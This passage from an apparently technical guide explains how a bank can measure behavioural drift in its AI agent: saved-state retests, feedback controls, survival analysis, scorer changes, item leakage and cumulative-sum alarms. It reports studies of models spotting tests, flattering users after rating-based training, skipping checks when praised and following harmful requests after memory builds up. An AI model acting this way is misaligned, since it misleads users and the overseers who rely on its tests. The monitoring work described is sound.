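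Two language models rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 on average for how likely they were to come from a test rather than a real user. Among the 30 self-interest items, those that looked most like tests did not drift more or less than the others. This is only mildly reassuring, because Kaplan had no real user questions for comparison.

Even if the bank cares only about the difference between two versions, a new model that is better at spotting tests could score higher without behaving any better with staff. The bank should base its test items on real requests, with names and account details changed, and give the agent the same tools and surroundings it has at work.

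### How far the results apply to agents

Kaplan's main experiments used chat questions rather than tasks with tools, which could matter. Dubiński and colleagues describe an experiment at Anthropic in which further safety training removed the misalignment a model showed on chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained on agent tasks. Kaplan also tested only two small models, with a single training run for most doses. All the drift came from fine-tuning, and a provider's update may change behaviour in other ways.

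A dose isn't a standard unit either, because the effect of a given share of bad training data depends on the data and the model. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became clearly less safe when 10% of its training answers were incorrect, while Dubiński and colleagues saw almost no change on ordinary questions when 90% of the training data was insecure code. Kaplan's doses can be used to check whether the test responds to a change and whether larger doses produce larger readings, but not whether a reading of 30 points is accurate, because there is no independent measurement of the drift.

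Testing only with reasoning off could also miss risks, because reasoning does not always make a model safer. *SafeRBench* (2025) compared the two modes in Qwen3 models and found that reasoning increased risk in the smallest model, reduced it in medium-sized ones and increased it again in the largest. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) developed a training method that made a medium-sized Qwen model safer, including on agent tasks, and found that reasoning before the answer was crucial to the method's success. Reasoning can raise risk in one model and lower it in another, so the bank has to measure the effect in its own agent.

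### Steps for an agent evaluator

The bank probably can't fine-tune its provider's model, but it can create a known fault by changing the agent's instructions. Suppose it copies the agent and removes the rule about second signatures from the copy. The original agent passes 78% of the runs and the faulty copy passes 28%, a difference of 50 points. If the bank replaces a random 14% of the original agent's runs with runs from the faulty copy, the expected score falls by 0.14 × 50, or seven points. That is the minimum detectable drift of the bank's 40-item test, so the test should detect the fall at least about 80% of the time. Unlike training on harmful data, mixing runs this way has a known effect on the score.

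The full procedure could be:

1. Write down the acceptable drift for each behaviour, and decide how to score runs that never finish.
2. List every reasoning setting the agent will use, including any shorter setting for busy periods. Carry out the remaining steps separately for each one, with the same time and token limits as at work.
3. Run the unchanged agent in two batches, label them "old" and "new", and put them through the full analysis. It should find no drift apart from the expected rate of false alarms.
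4. Run the faulty copy, along with a control copy whose instructions have a harmless edit of similar length. The test should detect the fault but not the harmless edit.
5. Mix runs from the original and the faulty copy in several proportions, and predict the drop for each. Repeat the random draw many times and count how often the test detects the change. If it misses more than planned, add items or runs.
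6. Compare the real old and new versions side by side on the same items. For each behaviour, report the drift with its confidence interval and the minimum detectable drift. If there is no detectable drift, report the equivalence bound too.
7. Keep the full record of every run, so that a better scorer can mark both versions again later.

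## Measuring drift caused by feedback and memory

Once the new agent is at work, the bank's staff approve some of its answers and correct others, and the agent stores notes about both. Its model stays the same while its memory grows, whereas Kang and colleagues changed an agent's model and kept its memory fixed. The bank wants to know how much of any change in the agent comes from the feedback.

Retesting the working agent can't show whether user feedback changed its behaviour. The agent might store the test questions and treat them as more experience. Its behaviour might also change because of the work it has done, regardless of the feedback, or because the provider changed its servers.

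### A retest design with saved states

The bank can separate these causes by starting many copies from one saved state and treating them differently:

1. Save the agent's complete state, including its instructions, its memory and any files or tools it can change. Make 15 copies and divide them into three groups of five.
2. Give every copy the same recorded requests in the same order. After each answer, a script sends the rated copies the feedback under study, such as praise for fast approvals. The neutral copies get a message of similar length that expresses no opinion, and the silent copies get nothing.
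3. Save the state of each copy after 25, 50, 100 and 200 requests.
4. Test only duplicates of the saved states. Use a fresh duplicate for every run and delete it afterwards, so that the test leaves no trace in the copy that goes on working.
5. Retest the starting state at every checkpoint. If its score moves by more than the noise floor, the model, a tool or the scorer has probably changed.
6. Plot each group's score against the number of requests.
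7. Clear the memory of some duplicates at the end and test them again, to see whether the change reverses.

The difference between rated and neutral copies is the effect of the feedback's content, and the difference between neutral and silent copies is the effect of getting any message. Any change in the silent copies comes from the work itself. The test items must not appear among the recorded requests. If the bank wants to study long conversations rather than memory, it can save the conversation at each checkpoint, duplicate it, and add one test item to each duplicate.

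### Deciding what counts as learning

As with a model update, the bank should make two lists of test items before any copy of the agent starts work. The first is for items where the feedback should change the agent's answers, and the second is for items where it should not. If the feedback corrects the agent about a form's deadline, new wordings of the deadline question belong on the first list. Requests to skip a second signature and ordinary payments that the agent should approve belong on the second.

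A change counts as learning only if it moves an item on the first list in the right direction. Any change to an item on the second list that exceeds the noise floor is unwanted drift. This rule also covers bad feedback, such as a manager praising the agent for skipping a check. If the agent then skips more checks, it has adapted to its users, but not in a way the bank wants.

Some cases are less clear. After one correction, the agent might start looking up every deadline in the official list, which the bank would probably welcome. The bank should also decide in advance how to treat such changes.

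### A worked example

Suppose the bank tests praise for fast approvals, and the score is the share of runs in which the agent follows the signature rule.

| Group | Start | After 200 requests | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated | 78% | 66% | −12 points |
| Neutral | 78% | 75% | −3 points |
| Silent | 78% | 76% | −2 points |

The drift due to feedback is the change in the rated copies minus the change in the neutral ones, or −12 − (−3) = −9 points. In a simple before-and-after comparison, all 12 points would have seemed to come from the praise.

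The bank's copies are identical at the start, so the starting score cancels out and the effect is the difference between the final scores. In a study of people, the groups would differ slightly at the start, so the researchers would need to measure each one precisely then.

With 800 runs, the score of one copy has a standard error of about 1.4 points, but more runs of that copy don't measure how another copy would have developed. Suppose the five rated copies end at 71, 70, 69, 68 and 52, and the five neutral ones at 77, 76, 75, 74 and 73. Of the 252 ways to divide ten copies into two groups of five, only the real division and the same division with the labels swapped give a gap this large, so the p-value is 2/252, or 0.008. With three copies per group, the smallest possible p-value would be 0.10, so the bank needs at least four per group to get below 0.05.

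One copy fell to 52 while the others stayed near 70. Without it, the drift due to feedback would be 5.5 points instead of 9. Someone should read that copy's memory, because the average does not show what happened to it.

### Arguments and reading within a conversation

Feedback can change a model's behaviour before it is saved to memory. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and safety questions, let them discuss the topic with another model, and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. When the other model relied on presenting facts, GPT-5 changed its position in 72.7% of cases.

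The researchers also gave the models tasks in which the choice of tool implied a position. After the debates, GPT-5's choices had shifted in 40.6% of cases and Claude's in 40.0%, which means Claude's actions changed more often than its stated positions. In the persuasion experiments, stated positions changed within the first few rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on, so a test after two rounds would have missed much of the change in behaviour.

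Geng and colleagues repeated the discussions with three random seeds, but their main results don't include a neutral conversation of the same length or show how often a model changes its answer when asked the same question twice. Another of their experiments gives a hint of that rate. After GPT-5 researched political topics, its stated positions on political questions were quite stable, changing only 1.7% of the time. Its tool choices changed 9.9% of the time, and some of that may be ordinary variation.

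The sizes of the shifts also depend on the questions. The study used safety questions that one model answered and another refused, and responses to such borderline questions are probably easier to shift. The researchers measured the changes immediately, so we don't know how long they would last.

### A persona that fades without feedback

In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) show why the neutral group matters. They gave seven models personas with strong, moderate or weak signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Each model then described its working day over 18 turns to a partner that asked simple questions and offered no opinions. At turns 6, 12 and 18, the model rated its own symptoms from 0 to 36, and three of the seven models rated each conversation up to that point on the same scale.

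| Persona | Self-rating, turn 6 | Self-rating, turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 | Observers, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Moderate | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| None | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The self-ratings probably stayed level because the persona description was still in the prompt. The observers' ratings fell by 3.5 points for the strong persona and 2.4 for the moderate one, although nobody had given the model feedback. A bank without a neutral group could have wrongly attributed a decline like this to user feedback.

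The experiment had plenty of repeats, with about 20 conversations for each combination of model, persona and prompt. The models without a persona are a weak control, because a rating of 1.4 can hardly fall. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues note that the conversations may have moved away from the symptoms, or that the observers may have judged longer transcripts differently. Agreement between the observers fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18. A better test would give the observers excerpts of equal length from early and late turns, in random order.

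The 3.5-point decline in observer ratings is 1.4 times the standard deviation among strong personas at turn 6. The turn still accounts for only 1.3% of the variance in the ratings, because the personas differ so much from each other.

### Memories of past work

Notes in memory can carry a change in an agent's behavior from one conversation to the next. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent work on software problems for three rounds and store summaries of its strategies. They then asked it for harmful code. Without the memory, the agent refused 99.4% of the requests and produced working harmful code for 0.6% (the attack success rate). With the memory, it refused 54.4% and produced working harmful code for 20.6%.

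The researchers report a single figure for each condition and no control with unrelated text of the same length. Noise is unlikely to explain a 45-point fall in refusals, but the comparison can't show which part of the memory caused it.

A second experiment followed a customer service agent through 100 rounds with simulated users, testing it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began to associate refunds with high ratings. The experiment covers only one run of one agent, and each test request accounts for ten points of the score. If the agent's states were saved, an evaluator could rerun it from round 50 with a neutral message in place of that rating and check whether it still becomes less safe.

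Shao and colleagues also handwrote 40 histories in which a harmful shortcut had earned good ratings, and gave them to seven models. Over three runs, the models took actions that harmed users or the business in an average of 71.8% of cases, compared with none when they had no memory. This comparison shows that the histories caused the harm, but measuring how much the ratings contributed would have required testing the same histories without the ratings.

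An agent's record can also make it less safe when every task in it was harmless. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, had agents collect experience from ordinary web and household tasks and then gave them harmful requests. As a control, they replaced the retrieved memories with extra instructions of the same length. These are the attack success rates on BrowserART, a benchmark for web agents:

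| Model | No memory | Memories of harmless tasks | Extra instructions | Effect of the content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% | 13 points |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% | 5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% | 15 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% | 10 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% | 11 points |

The last column is the rate with memories minus the rate with extra instructions. The published scores have no error bars, so a rise of five points could be noise. But in a related experiment with memories collected in advance, the rate rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks, which would be very unlikely by chance.

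Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to a bias towards action, because the memories describe how to complete tasks and not when to refuse them. But on the household benchmark, 18% to 39% of the cases that turned unsafe did so because the agent became more skilled. It had previously failed at the harmful task by accident, and the memories helped it produce the right output format. An evaluator should therefore record failed attempts separately from refusals.

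Storing refusals of harmful requests limited the damage, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. The bank therefore needs ordinary payments on its list of things that should not change.

### Ratings that reward the wrong behaviour

Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, come closest to isolating the effect of ratings. They gave nine models a memory of correct and misleading notes and asked three rounds of related questions, storing each answer in memory. In one condition, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and criticised careful answers. For 108 requests for advice, the table shows the share of answers that were unsafe in the first and third rounds.

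| Model | Without feedback | With biased feedback | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% to 59% | 49% to 78% | 19 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% to 55% | 66% to 80% | 26 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69% to 63% | 69% to 77% | 14 points |
| GPT-4o | 89% to 92% | 87% to 94% | 4 points |

A before-and-after comparison would give an effect of 14 points for Gemini, about half the real effect. GPT-4o started so high that it had little room to get worse.

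The condition without feedback is needed because each round used different questions. With no memory, Qwen3-32B gave unsafe answers to 50.5% of the first-round questions and 71.7% of the second-round ones, so the second round was probably harder. Both conditions used the same questions, so the subtraction removes this difference.

Xie and colleagues set the temperature to zero and report no repeat runs. However, their two conditions are identical in the first round, before any feedback arrives, so that round serves as a repeat run. On the advice questions, each model's first-round scores differ by at most two points between conditions. On 83 tasks with tools, GPT-4o's scores differ by 7.5 points, so an effect of a few points on those tasks could be noise. Both conditions also begin with misleading notes in memory, so the experiment measures the added effect of biased ratings when such notes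 are already present.

### Ratings used in training

When a developer trains a model on users' ratings, the feedback changes the model, so clearing an agent's memory can't undo the change. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users, reinforcing their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

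OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. This reward and several other changes had each looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI had tested the model's mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and safety. Experts had tried the model by hand, and a small group of users had received it in an A/B test, which compares two versions with real users. The automated test results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

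The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it counted good user ratings as success, and training had already rewarded the model for them. A model that had learned to flatter would do well in both training and the test. If the bank lets staff approval shape its agent, it should not use staff approval to decide whether the agent has drifted.

Neither account compares the update with a control trained the same way but without the user ratings, so nobody can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. Operators outside OpenAI can only treat such a change as a model update and compare the two versions side by side.

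### How long an agent lasts before its first departure

Survival analysis can estimate how many requests an agent handles before it first breaks a rule, which a score after 200 requests doesn't show. Medical researchers use it to study the time until death or relapse. For each copy of the agent, the bank records the request at which it first skipped a signature. If a copy hadn't skipped one when observation ended, the bank records the last request observed, and statisticians call that copy censored. Leaving out the censored copies would make the agent look worse than it is.

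The hazard is the share of copies still following the rule at the start of a period that depart during it. The Kaplan-Meier method estimates the share that survive by multiplying over the periods:

survival = product of (1 − departures / copies at risk)

Suppose the bank follows 20 copies, and two of them crash after request 100.

| Requests | Copies at risk | Departures | Hazard | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
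| 1 to 50 | 20 | 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 51 to 100 | 19 | 2 | 11% | 85% |
| 101 to 150 | 15 | 3 | 20% | 68% |
| 151 to 200 | 12 | 3 | 25% | 51% |

A first departure is not evidence of drift. An agent that has always skipped 1% of signature checks has an 87% chance of skipping at least one in 200 requests. Its hazard stays constant if the requests stay equally difficult. Drift would appear as a rising hazard, as in the table, or as a higher hazard in the rated copies than in the neutral ones.

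*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applied the method to 84,540 runs of a task based on the marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take one marshmallow or keep waiting for two. Each of the eight models ran about 165 times under each of 64 combinations of conditions, such as different personas. On average, 17.6% of the agents took the marshmallow early, including 6.2% at the first step. These figures imply an average hazard of about 0.7% per step over the remaining steps.

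The pattern differed between models. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly flat hazard. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 tended to give in at the start, while the hazard for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small peaked once early and again late. Two models with the same final score could therefore need checks at different times.

The hazard can fall without any agent becoming steadier if the agents most likely to give in leave first. In this study, the odds of giving in at any step were 8.65 times as high for agents with a child persona as for those with an adult one, so the remaining agents were increasingly the patient ones.

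Bogdanov and colleagues estimated that ratio with a regression that gives each step its own baseline hazard and assumes that a condition multiplies the odds by the same factor at every step. The different patterns make this assumption doubtful for comparisons between models. The study demonstrates the method, but it did not vary feedback, so it doesn't measure the effect of ratings. It also doesn't measure rule-breaking, since the rules allowed agents to take the marshmallow at any time.

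### A proposed index of stability

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes a single number for the behaviour of a group of agents over time. The Agent Stability Index is a weighted average of 12 measures, each scaled from 0 to 1:

| Group of measures | Weight |
|---|---|
| Consistency of responses | 0.30 |
| Use of tools | 0.25 |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 |
| Behavioural boundaries, such as new kinds of errors and how often people have to step in | 0.20 |

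Rath uses the first 20 interactions as the baseline and calculates the index over windows of 50 interactions. Drift is defined as an index below 0.75 for three consecutive windows.

The evidence for the index comes entirely from 847 simulated workflows. Drift cut task success from 87.3% to 50.6% in the simulation, but this drop follows from the simulation's assumptions and is weak evidence of how real agents behave. Rath also doesn't derive the 0.75 threshold from how much an unchanged agent varies.

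Averaging could hide serious failures. If all three boundary measures fell from 1 to 0 and the others stayed perfect, the index would still be 0.80, and no alarm would go off. The individual measures may be a useful checklist, but the bank should give each its own noise floor and limit.

### Whether the change reverses

Clearing the memory should bring the bank's copies back to 78%, within the noise floor, because their model has not changed. If it doesn't, the agent may have altered a file or tool that the reset missed. But a full reset deletes everything useful the agent has learned, so the bank should test smaller repairs too, such as removing a single note or correcting the agent.

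Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, define a recovery score for this purpose:

recovery = 1 − (distance from the reference after correction / distance from the reference after drift)

If a correction raises the rated copies' score from 66% to 72%, their distance from the starting score falls from 12 points to six, so recovery is 0.5. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent that its memories were only for reference, the attack success rate fell from 20.6% to 13.1%, a recovery of 0.38, and refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, a recovery of 0.28. Recovery is a ratio of two noisy differences, so it is unstable when the drift is small.

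Perrier and Bennett also propose a persistence score, which divides the distance between each session and the next by the largest distance between any two sessions, then subtracts the result from 1. An agent that drifts steadily can therefore score higher than one that barely changes. An agent that takes ten equal steps in one direction scores 0.9, while one that alternates between two almost identical descriptions of itself scores 0. The bank should instead compare every saved state with the starting one.

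A fix can improve an agent's score without making the agent less susceptible to feedback. Xie and colleagues gave their models web search and a tool for correcting misleading memories, which lowered GPT-5's share of unsafe answers in the first round from 49% to 16%. With biased feedback, the share still rose 30 points to 46% by the third round, compared with a rise of 29 points without the tools.

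The decline in safety is also unlikely to reverse on its own. Zhao and colleagues tested their agents after every 20 tasks, and none returned to its original level of safety. Safety continued to decline in longer experiments of up to 800 steps.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on whether repairs last once an agent starts learning again. Deleting a bad note may leave behind a summary or stored procedure that the note shaped. The bank should therefore give its repaired copies another 100 requests with the same feedback, then test them again.

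## Keeping results comparable over months of monitoring

The bank's new agent is now in daily use, and the bank plans to repeat its tests every week. Over several months, the test can change. The provider may update the model that scores the replies, test items may end up in training data, or the agent may start wording its answers in a way the scoring program can't parse. Any of these can change the agent's score even if the agent does its job exactly as before.

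### When equal scores mean the same thing

A score means the same thing before and after a change only if the test has measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) formally defines this as subjects with the same level of a trait having the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. For the bank, the groups are its agent before and after a change.

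Psychologists usually test for invariance with a factor model:

answer to an item = intercept + loading × trait + noise

*Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* describes the loading as the direct effect of the trait on the item, and the intercept as the expected answer from someone with an average level of the trait. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* explains the three usual levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before:

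| Level | What stays the same | What researchers may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same items measure the same traits | Not yet the scores |
| Metric | The loadings too | How traits relate to other things |
| Scalar | The intercepts too | Average levels of the trait |

The bank wants to compare levels, so it needs scalar invariance. Suppose the agent rates the risk of a payment from 1 to 5 on one item, as a measure of caution. If an update makes the model tend to choose higher numbers, the item's intercept and the score both rise, but the agent is no more cautious.

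The bank can't run the full test because it has only one agent in two or three versions, and estimating loadings, like estimating Cronbach's alpha, takes many different subjects. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, likewise calls such modelling generally infeasible for a single custom model. A panel of a dozen models would help only a little. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) warns that statistical models of right-or-wrong items become unstable when few language models are available to calibrate them. A high Cronbach's alpha can't replace the test either. Contreras cites a study of three language models in which a Big Five questionnaire failed the invariance test even where alpha looked acceptable.

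### Anchor items and items that shift on their own

The simplest substitute is a set of anchor items, which stay identical on every occasion. As Federiakin explains, psychometricians hold the properties of these items constant in their models so they can compare scores from tests that otherwise contain different questions. Most of the bank's 40 items should be anchors, and their wording should never change, even to correct a small mistake.

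Anchors can also reveal an item that shifts differently from the rest, which psychometricians call differential item functioning. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tested for this in 250 mathematics problems, using as anchors the 63 whose difficulty ranking was most stable across languages. Depending on the language, 34% to 63% of the other 187 problems were harder or easier, relative to English, than predicted from the anchors. Translation is a bigger change than most model updates, so a smaller share of the bank's items should shift this way after an update.

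For its own check, the bank can calculate the change in the log odds of success on each item, subtract the average change on the anchors, and rerun the items that stand out. Suppose most items barely move after an update, but success on three that contain the word "urgent" falls by 40 points. The new model may read the word differently, which would be a fault in the items, or the agent may have become worse at resisting pressure. With only one agent, no statistic can separate these explanations, so somebody has to read the runs. The bank should not delete items just because they moved, since that would remove the drift it is looking for.

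### Refusals and unreadable answers

A pass rate can also change because the agent answers fewer questions. Suppose that in 100 runs an agent passes 80, fails 15 and refuses 5. After an update it passes 72, fails 8 and refuses 20. Its pass rate has risen from 84% to 90% among the runs it answered, but fallen from 80% to 72% among all runs. The bank should report passes, failures, refusals and unreadable answers separately. Refusals are common on some tests. Contreras cites a rate of nearly 30% for major models given standard questionnaires made for people.

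Scorers produce unreadable output too. In *SciIntBench* (2026), two models judged the same 21,600 replies. GPT-5.5 returned 108 judgements that the program could not read, and Claude Opus 4.7 returned 979. If the program had counted these as failures, switching from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.7 would have lowered the pass rate by up to four percentage points.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, show how a hidden rule for handling unreadable outputs can spoil a result. They had pairs of models debate which of two answers was better, and accuracy rose by up to 32 points between the first round and the last. But their program recorded an unreadable verdict in the first round as a vote for answer A and didn't log how often this happened, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the debate. They recommend logging every unreadable output and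 comparing two scorers only on items that both could score. The bank should also check the excluded items, because the hardest cases may be among them.

### When the scorer is updated

If the scorer changes between two measurements, the bank can separate its effect from the agent's by scoring the stored replies from both dates with both scorers:

| Stored replies | Old scorer | New scorer |
|---|---|---|
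| January | 78% | 72% |
| June | 77% | 71% |

The agent lost one point, and the new scorer grades six points lower than the old one. Comparing the old scorer's January score with the new scorer's June score would have shown a seven-point decline.

New scorers are not always stricter, and a shift in the average is not the only thing that can go wrong. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models rate the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a different, specific justification for each. Each problem needs its own remedy:

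| What changed | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The scale | Scores shift, but their order stays the same | Calibrate the new scorer |
| The order | Replies trade places more often than when one version scores them twice | Rescore the stored replies, or keep the old scorer |
| The resolution | Most replies get the same score | Don't use the new scorer |

They propose running about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples to diagnose problems with a new scorer before it goes into use. When they tested this on the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the two versions' scores fell on opposite sides of the pass mark for 12.5% of 48 examples, and the diagnosis was a shifted scale. On a larger set the disagreement was 33%, and calibration reduced it only to 19%, so the small check had underestimated the problem. One of their warning signs is that more than half the scores have the same value, but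 this is normal in pass-or-fail scoring. The bank should instead check whether the new scorer still separates replies that people have marked as good from those they have marked as bad.

The safest policy is to keep the old scorer for as long as possible and, when it is no longer available, to rescore all the stored replies with its successor. An open model run on the bank's own computers is the best choice for this. Zhang and Yang caution that even a dated version of a hosted model does not guarantee fixed weights.

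To catch a silent change in the scorer, the bank can regularly rescore a set of old replies that people have already marked. These replies never change, so any change in their scores must come from the scorer. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested this by replacing one Gemini model with another partway through a stream of 1,200 items. With 200 marked replies and one rescoring for every five items, the monitor detected the switch in all 60 trials on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 replies and one rescoring for every 20 items, it detected the switch in only four of 60 trials on each dataset.

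Even a frozen scorer needs to be checked against human scores. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that a judge can stop agreeing with human evaluators when the cases it scores change, for example because users behave differently or the application has new rules. People at the bank should therefore score a new sample of replies every few months.

### How many measures survive a change of scorer

Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, tested how far scores depend on the scoring model. They divided 15 calls to a contact centre into 552 segments and had each of three models score every segment four times on up to 213 measures, such as the caller's engagement or emotional state. They classed a measure as highly reliable if the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single scoring was at least 0.9.

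| Scoring model | Highly reliable measures, out of 213 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o audio | 88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 126 |
| All three | 31 |

Before averaging, 31 measures were reliable on all three models, but only nine of them also had nearly identical values on all three. Averaging four scorings raised the number of reliable measures to 89, of which only 19 had nearly identical values. This is because averaging reduces a scorer's random noise but not its systematic bias.

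A newer scorer can also be more reliable overall but less reliable on the measures that matter. Between the two Gemini versions, the number of highly reliable measures rose from 46 to 126, but among the 12 measures used to personalise a service, it fell from 11 to four. The comparison used older models and only 15 calls, so the exact counts may not apply to the bank's scorer.

### Items that leak

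A model may do well on an item because the item was in its training data. The item might have been published, or the provider may train on its customers' requests if the contract allows it. When Zhang and Yang asked their scorers to identify the research proposals, the newer Qwen model correctly named 29% and the older one 12%. This is a sign of earlier exposure, though a model might also work out a title from the text.

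Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin compare the problem to item exposure in human testing and recommend generating new scenarios instead of reusing a fixed list. But a test with new items every week has no anchors, the repeated items that make scores comparable from one week to the next. A compromise is to write 80 items, divide them at random, use 40 every week and hold back the other 40. The bank runs the held-back items once at the start and then only after a model update or a suspicious improvement, because each use exposes them to the provider.

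Suppose that after an update, scores rise from 78% to 86% on the weekly items and from 77% to 78% on the hidden ones. The weekly gain is seven points larger. With 20 runs per item on each occasion, and changes that vary between items as much as in the bank's pilot, this difference has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so it is only just significant. That is still enough reason to retire the weekly items whose scores rose most and examine them closely.

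When new test items replace old ones, their scores need to be linked to the old scale. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses anchor items of known difficulty, to which evaluators can link new items. That calibration uses a panel of models. With a single agent, evaluators can instead run the old and new items side by side for two weeks while nothing else changes. If the agent scores five points lower on the new items, they are five points harder for that version. The gap may differ for the next version, so evaluators should measure it again after each update.

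### When to raise an alarm

Suppose the bank tracks 20 measures and tests each one weekly at the 5% level. Even if nothing changes, it will get an average of 20 × 0.05 = 1 false alarm a week, and its staff will soon stop reading them. Testing more often makes this worse. When Li repeated a 5% test after every new observation, the test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

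A cumulative sum chart has fewer false alarms and is better at finding small, lasting changes, because it adds up evidence from week to week. For each measure, the bank calculates how far this week's score is below the baseline:

z = (baseline score − this week's score) / standard error

S = max(0, previous S + z − 0.5)

S starts at 0, and the alarm goes off when it reaches 5. Subtracting 0.5 keeps small random losses from adding up. The minimum of 0 prevents a run of good weeks from pushing S so low that it would hide a later decline.

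Suppose the agent has suffered a lasting loss of one standard error. Then z averages 1, S grows by about 0.5 a week, and the alarm takes about ten weeks:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.8 | 1.9 | −0.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| S | 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 5.1 |

No single week in this example is significant at the 5% level. A simpler rule is to raise an alarm whenever one score falls three standard errors below the baseline. The next table compares the average number of checks before an alarm, assuming independent, normally distributed errors:

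| Lasting loss, in standard errors | Cumulative sum chart | Single limit of three standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 930 | 740 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 160 |
| 1 | 10 | 44 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2 |

With 20 measures, the chart would give a false alarm about every 46 weeks. The single limit detects sudden, large losses slightly faster, so the bank could use both and accept a few more false alarms. To detect increases as well, the bank needs a second chart with the sign of z reversed. If an agent does something serious, such as deleting a customer's record, the bank should respond without waiting for a chart.

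At 400 runs a week, the bank's standard error is 1.9 points, so it would take ten weeks to detect a lasting loss of about two points. More runs or more frequent checks would shorten that time.

### What correlated errors do

Both rules can raise false alarms far more often when errors are not independent. If all the runs in a week share a slow server or a faulty tool, weekly scores vary more than the formula predicts. If the true standard deviation is 1.5 times the assumed one, the average time to a false alarm falls from 930 checks to about 70 for the chart, and from 740 to 44 for the single limit. The bank should therefore estimate its standard error from the scatter of weekly scores while the agent is unchanged, and spread its runs over the week in case performance follows a daily or weekly cycle.

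Errors that carry over from one week to the next affect the chart more than the single limit, because the chart adds them up. If errors in neighbouring weeks correlate at 0.5, the chart gives a false alarm after fewer than 100 checks on average. The single limit gives about as many false alarms as it would if the errors were independent, but they come in clusters.

An error in the baseline affects every comparison. With 800 runs, the baseline has a standard error of 1.4 points. If it is 1.4 points too high, an unchanged agent will seem to have a lasting loss in performance, and the chart will give a false alarm after about 19 checks, compared with about 90 for the single limit. The baseline therefore needs many more runs than a weekly check.

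Errors can also be correlated across measures. If one scorer marks all 20 measures, a change in that scorer can set off many alarms at once, so the bank should look for a shared cause before investigating each alarm separately.

Li offers an alternative that does not require weekly errors to follow a normal distribution. It multiplies together the results of successive bets that the scorer has changed. If the scorer has not changed, the product has an average of at most 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often somebody checks. On one dataset, this method detected the change of Gemini model in 97% of trials. The Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of the cumulative sum chart, detected it in 8%, with a threshold that Li had set to limit false alarms over the whole stream. This is one setting of one test, but it shows that keeping the false-alarm rate low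 can make a test miss small changes.

### Testing a subset each week

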